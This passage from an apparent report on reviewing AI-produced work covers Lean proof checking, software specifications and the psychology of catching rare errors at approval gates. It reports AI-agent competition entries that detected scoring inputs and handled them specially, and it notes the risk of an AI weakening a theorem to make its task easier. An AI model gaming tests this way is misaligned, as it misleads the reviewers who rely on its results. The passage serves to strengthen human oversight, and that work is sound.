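Even when OpenAI supplied Lean code, readers still had to find out what it proved. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, Buzzard notes that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, manuscript 194 presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive result but not the conjecture.

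OpenAI never said the Lean code covered every main result, but a reader who sees the code beside a manuscript could easily assume that it does. More than a month after the release, nobody had systematically tested the collection.

Lean also doesn't check the written paper. An author can have a correct formal proof and an explanation that contains mistakes or that nobody can follow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers have begun to use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in a way that others can understand. Anthropic is enthusiastic about formal proofs but doesn't think they should replace readable explanations. If a theorem matters mainly because the method used to prove it could solve other problems, a proof that nobody understands provides only part of the theorem's value.

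Checking a proof with a kernel doesn't establish who deserves credit for it either, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it. In June 2026, mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They warned that AI companies were bypassing peer review and threatening the integrity of proof and attribution, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Better proof checkers would only partly address the bypassing of peer review, because reviewers judge more than correctness.

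Maintainers of a shared library must also decide whether correct code belongs in it. Mathlib's reviewers consider whether the code is a good foundation for later work, and Anthropic says its Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The Next Web reports that Mathlib had about 3,000 open proposals in September, more than 600 of them in active review, and that it did not accept AI reviews. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

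### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer who receives a paper with a finished Lean proof could work in this order.

1. Write down the paper's main claim in ordinary language before opening the code. Include any convention that the paper leaves unstated, such as whether zero counts as a natural number.
2. Compile the code in an isolated environment with fixed versions of Lean and its libraries. List the axioms and run a second kernel. Return the proof if it contains `sorry`, or an extra axiom that no expert has agreed to.
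3. Find the formal statement that corresponds to the main claim, and compare the two assumption by assumption. If the code proves only a corollary, approve it only as a proof of that corollary.
4. Read each definition that the statement uses, until you reach definitions that Mathlib's community has already reviewed. Test them on small cases such as zero, one and the empty set, and look for division of whole numbers.
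5. Ask an AI model, preferably not the one that wrote the statement, to disprove it, find a suspiciously short proof or show that its assumptions conflict. Check any proof it offers in Lean, and decide personally whether its other objections are right.
6. Copy the approved statement and its definitions into a protected file, and have comparator confirm that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.
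7. Record what the approval covers, including the software versions. Leave the paper's explanation, originality and importance to a separate review by people who know the field.

If nobody has written the proof yet, the reviewer should settle the formal statement first, or a prover may spend days on the wrong theorem. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows this order. It translated 479 pages of mathematics into about 154,000 lines of Lean in three weeks. The system did not let the AI change any statement while writing the proofs, so the AI could not make its task easier by weakening a theorem.

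But the system accepted each statement based only on Lean's feedback, and Tao's faulty inequality also compiled. The system links the Lean code to the source text, so a person can still compare the two.

Comparing a Lean statement with the original text is easiest for a famous problem whose formal statement many people have already examined. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow points out that an ordinary lemma in a new preprint is much harder, because an average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version matches the text. Elliot Glazer, also in that discussion, thinks the best advice for such a referee may be to consult a Lean expert. Demand for those experts is likely to grow. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results, so journals can expect many more papers with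 Lean code attached.

A journal can test its reviewers by planting errors, as can be done at any other approval gate. It could remove an assumption from a correct formal statement or replace ordinary division with whole-number division. It should include changes that leave the statement true but weaker, because no kernel will catch them.

### Software proved against a specification

Programmers can use the same method to prove that a program meets a specification, a precise account of what it must do. The specification takes the place of the formal statement, and a person has to approve it. For example, a specification might require a sorting program to return a list in ascending order but not require the list to contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. A reviewer can look for such gaps by asking an AI model for the simplest program that would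 pass.

A proof's main advantage over tests is that it covers every input that meets its assumptions. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) shows what tests can miss. The researchers audited the five highest-ranked entries in a competition to write fast programs for a standard matrix calculation. Entrants could use AI agents, and the winning program ran 107 times faster than the competition's baseline. All five entries had passed every accuracy test.

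The researchers then ran 1,050 more tests, using the competition's own input generator and accuracy checker. The winner failed 155 of them, and two other entries failed about a third. The fourth-ranked entry failed only three, which a small extra test could easily have missed. The slower baseline program passed them all. Four of the five entries contained code that recognised the kinds of input used for scoring and handled them specially. A reviewer who saw only the original test results would have had no reason to reject any of the five.

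This calculation is a good candidate for proof because its accuracy requirements are short and explicit. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite three conditions that make software easier to verify: an authoritative document defines what people want, a stable formal interface limits what the program must handle, and an existing program shows how it should behave. A compiler or an encryption routine may meet all three. A program that ranks job applicants probably meets none, because people disagree about what a good ranking is and a proof about the code can't settle that disagreement.

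Even where a specification is possible, the supporting theorems may be missing. Fountoulakis and colleagues found only 13 theorems and lemmas about the accuracy or stability of numerical methods among the roughly 182,000 in Mathlib. They are building a library to fill this gap. They have also proposed a system that would use the library to assess programs, but have not yet described it in detail.

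A software proof also has to describe the program that actually runs. Unlike a mathematical theorem, a program that has been proved correct can still fail after compilation, or on hardware that rounds numbers differently from the model in the proof. The Lean flaw that Trail of Bits found was a mismatch of this kind, between a function's logical definition and its compiled code. The reviewer of a verified program therefore needs to ask which compiler and hardware the proof assumes to be correct, and to keep testing the finished program on the machines where people will use it.

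## Keeping reviewers able to catch rare errors

Unlike a proof checker, which changes the question that people have to answer, most checkers leave the question the same and make errors rarer. Suppose a program writes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a checker catches 80 of the errors without rejecting any good outputs. The reviewer then receives 920 outputs with 20 errors. A reviewer who detects 60 percent of errors will catch 12, or one for every 77 outputs read. If a better checker catches 98 of the 100 errors, 902 outputs with two errors remain, and the same reviewer reads about 750 outputs for each error caught. At four minutes per output, that takes about 50 hours instead of five.

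If the long gaps between errors halve the reviewer's detection rate, the figure doubles to about 1,500 outputs. Even then, only about 1.4 errors escape on average, compared with eight under the old checker. A reviewer who caught nothing would let only two through, so the better checker is worth having. But the reviewer now adds very little for the same hours of work, and may be less able to take over if the checker fails.

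### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search simulated baggage images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

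Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal screening work, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so an expert who expected to find cancer could see those seven. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study and that no patient depended on it, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

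A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An approval gate with two errors in 902 outputs has an overall error rate of 0.22 percent, and any one type of error will be rarer still.

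The largest review of this research suggests that rarity mainly affects how much evidence people want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

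Reluctance to report rare things is a bad habit at an approval gate where a missed error does far more harm than a second look. Evans and colleagues point out that this reluctance is often sensible in other settings, because most apparent sightings of a flying saucer, for example, are something else.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. If nearly all of this feedback confirms that an output was fine, the reviewer comes to expect no errors.

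Reviewers may also miss rare errors because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Designers need to know the cause because breaks might help a reviewer whose mind wanders but probably won't help one who notices something odd and decides it isn't worth reporting.

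Nearly all this evidence comes from image searches, and the effect could be larger or smaller for people reading reports or code. If it carries over to reading, Lijo's formula for review time underestimates the time needed to catch rare errors, because it assumes that a minute of reading is equally likely to find an error that is present, however rare errors are.

### Pooling reviewers

Having several people review each output works poorly if rarity biases them all in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 percent of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven people raised the miss rate slightly. If the average person is more likely than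 not to miss something, a majority is even more likely to miss it.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20 percent of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. Another set of images, a third of all those people saw, had known answers, and people received feedback only on these. Cancerous cells appeared in 20 percent of the known images for some groups and in 50 percent for others. Some groups answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

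When half of the images with known labels were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Feedback on those images had changed what they expected to see, even though the unlabeled images were as likely to be cancerous as before.

Correcting the pooled answers afterwards gave the best results. With 20 percent of the known images cancerous, pooling nine yes-or-no answers missed 28 percent of cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities instead, their averages were consistently too low. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29 and 43 percent were cancerous, but a 50 percent cut-off labelled them all healthy. Epping and colleagues used the known images to estimate how far to adjust these probabilities, first for each person and then for the group. The miss rate fell to about 9 percent, with false alarms on about 3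 percent of healthy cells. Adjusting only each person's answers made the results worse, and the pooled answers missed about 55 percent of cancerous cells.

A gate could copy this by asking reviewers how likely each output is to be wrong and sending back any they rate above a cut-off well below 50 percent. The team would need enough known errors to set that cut-off. It would also need to test the method at its own error rate, because far fewer than 20 percent of the outputs a reviewer sees are wrong once a good checker has screened them.

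### Mixing in known errors

Reviewers see errors more often when some are planted in their routine work. Many countries require airports to do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only one helped people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy, inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, also led to more false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that scattering planted targets through the work was as effective as a single burst, and false alarms stayed rare.

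In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 students searched displays of 24 shapes for a T or an O. Planted targets raised the detection rate for real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at shapes resembling the target planted more often, but didn't inspect more shapes before giving up. In another experiment, a target that the researchers never planted became no easier to find. Planting wrong numbers in reports may therefore not help reviewers notice a missing caveat.

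Planting errors improves detection but gives reviewers more to read. In the example with two errors in 902 outputs, adding 98 planted errors would make one output in ten wrong. If that raised detection from 68.0 to 75.6 percent, the reviewer would read about 661 outputs per real error caught, compared with 663 without planting. That is almost no improvement, even before counting the work of making the errors. If detection had fallen from 60 to 30 percent and planting restored it to 60, the reviewer would read about 833 outputs per real error caught instead of about 1,500.

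Adding a second reviewer may work as well as planting errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. But planted errors also measure what share of errors reviewers catch, which a second reviewer doesn't do directly.

False feedback can also reduce the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became more willing to report targets after being falsely told that they had missed some. An employer that did this to its reviewers would risk losing their trust.

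### Paying reviewers to stay vigilant

Reviewers also have less incentive to look for errors when errors are rare. The management researchers Bastani and Cachon argue that the pay needed to keep human supervisors vigilant rises as AI improves.

Suppose a reviewer needs an extra $1 per output to check carefully instead of skimming, and skimming catches nothing. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be free of errors. With 20 errors in 920 outputs and a 60 percent detection rate, careful checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 1.3 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $77 to make checking worthwhile. With two errors in 902 outputs, it has to be at least $752. Nearly every output earns the bonus whether or not anyone checked it, so the employer is paying almost entirely for the quality of the drafts.

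Paying only for errors caught is much cheaper. The bonus per catch still has to be $752, but the employer pays it about once in 752 outputs, or $1 per output on average. However, a reviewer might wait months for a bonus, and somebody has to confirm that each catch is a real error. Planting errors makes bonuses more frequent, and if one output in ten is wrong, about $17 per catch is enough. The employer should also deduct something for false rejections, or reviewers will profit from rejecting everything.

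Laboratory evidence suggests that rewards help people detect rare targets but can't fully compensate for their rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, assigning different rewards to different targets improved detection of the rare ones, but a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

### A better checker can weaken the people behind it

Gan and Gan consider a longer-term problem. Reviewers keep their skill by using it, and an organisation with an excellent checker has less reason to pay for practice. Their model treats the reviewer's skill and the checker as two sources of evidence about whether an output is wrong. With false rejections held at 5 percent, their illustration gives a detection rate of

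Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645).

*K* is the reviewer's trained skill, *G* is the information from the checker, and 0.25 is what an untrained person could contribute. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The constant 1.645 sets how strong the evidence must be before the reviewer rejects an output.

When an untrained reviewer gains one unit of skill, detection rises from 13 to 30 percent without a checker, from 47 to 59 percent with the weakest checker in the illustration (*G* = 2.25), and only from 99.1 to 99.4 percent with the strongest (*G* = 16). Training is therefore hardly worthwhile as long as the strongest checker is working.

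In a simplified version of their model with two periods, Gan and Gan prove that an organisation that minimises its total expected cost never invests more in skill when its checker improves, and invests less if it was investing anything. Its expected cost falls, but so does its ability to detect errors without the checker. The proof holds if the false-rejection rate is above about 2.3 percent, or if the checker can catch at least half of the errors with only an untrained person's help. The organisation in the model knows that skill will fade, so the result doesn't depend on complacency.

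The size of the loss comes from a simulation with assumed values. The simulation models three organisations that each pay the full cost of their errors. Their checkers work for a long period, and then all three checkers fail.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Detection while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
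| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Averaged over many periods in which the checker works or fails, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest (8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent). During failures, however, it misses more (41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent). Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm errors do during a failure. If failures and errors have a common cause, such as a software change that disables the checker and introduces bugs, the trade is worse than it appears from these figures.

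An organisation that bears only part of the harm maintains even less reviewer skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent.

Retraining reviewers after a failure doesn't protect the outputs they review before the training helps. Suppose reviewers lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required skill level until then, they have to start about 37 percent above it, unless training already under way will help sooner.

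### Evidence that checking skill fades

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Gan and Gan cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth after the centres introduced it, from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

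Because the study was observational, it can't show that the doctors had lost skill. They may have made less effort when the AI was off, or the patients may have differed. A stronger study would introduce the tool at different centres in random order and regularly test the same doctors without it. Gan and Gan propose such a trial, with training randomised separately to test whether training prevents any decline.

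Research on pilots supports the idea that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flight practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. In other research, pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than they kept the mental skills that manual flight requires. This is worrying for approval gates because review depends mostly on mental skills, although flying a plane and checking a report are very different tasks.

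### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Where it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Making and reading them | Known types of error that reviewers rarely see |
| Unaided practice | Slower review of some outputs | Gates that rely on people when the checker fails |
| Required hours | Time, and records of who did what | Teams where practice would otherwise lapse |
| Rotation | Handovers, and more people to train | Long, uneventful review sessions |
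| More false alarms | Good outputs sent back | Periods when the checker isn't working |
| Dropping the gate | Audits beforehand, and the loss of a fallback | Errors that cost less than the reading needed to catch them |

Unaided practice works best on drafts that the checker hasn't filtered. In the opening example, 50 filtered outputs would probably contain no errors, while 50 unfiltered drafts would contain about five. The reviewer could judge these drafts before seeing the checker's verdicts, so the checker would still protect users. At 12 minutes each, 50 drafts would take ten hours. Comparing the reviewer's judgments with the checker's verdicts would show the reviewer which errors they had missed, except those the checker also missed.

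Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also practise certain abnormal events and pass an operating test every year. US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

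The hours reviewers work are easy to count, but they don't show that reviewers can still catch errors, especially if they spend those hours approving sound outputs. An organisation also has to record how often reviewers practise catching errors. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

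Gan and Gan suggest that gates combine a minimum number of unaided checks with regular tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. The tests need to be large, because one with 100 wrong and 100 good outputs can reveal a big shortfall in skill but not the smaller loss that a reviewer in their simulation would suffer in a single period.

Rotating reviewers into other work breaks up long runs of correct outputs, which should help if their minds wander. Rotating them into drafting or investigating errors by hand might also maintain their skill. Moving them to a second queue where errors are just as rare would probably do neither. Rotation also gives each reviewer less time to build expertise in any one subject.

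Accepting more false alarms catches far more errors when the checker is down than when it is working. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker can raise its initial detection rate during a failure by about 29 percentage points if it accepts wrongly rejecting 20 percent of good outputs instead of 5 percent. With 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, reviewers would reject 135 more good outputs and catch 29 more errors, or about five extra false alarms per extra catch. If the same change raised detection by as much when the checker was working and left only two errors, reviewers would raise more than 230 extra false alarms per extra catch. A team could therefore agree on a stricter standard in advance and use it only during failures.

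Sometimes it is best to drop the gate. Suppose reviewers spend 50 hours reading for each error they catch. If an escaped error wastes ten hours, the gate takes five times as many hours as it saves, but if an error wastes 500, the gate is well worth keeping. Before dropping the gate, a team needs enough clean audits to show that the error rate is low. It also needs a plan for when the checker fails, because its former reviewers will be out of practice.

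That plan doesn't have to involve people. Unlike a reactor, which needs someone at the controls at all times, a database entry can often wait a day or two until the checker is working again. Gan and Gan note that the human reserve can be small, or even zero, if the organisation can safely delay decisions or use a second checker. Delay protects users only if somebody notices the failure, and a checker can go on passing outputs after the work has changed in ways it can't handle. The team should therefore keep testing it on new cases with known answers, drawn from current work.
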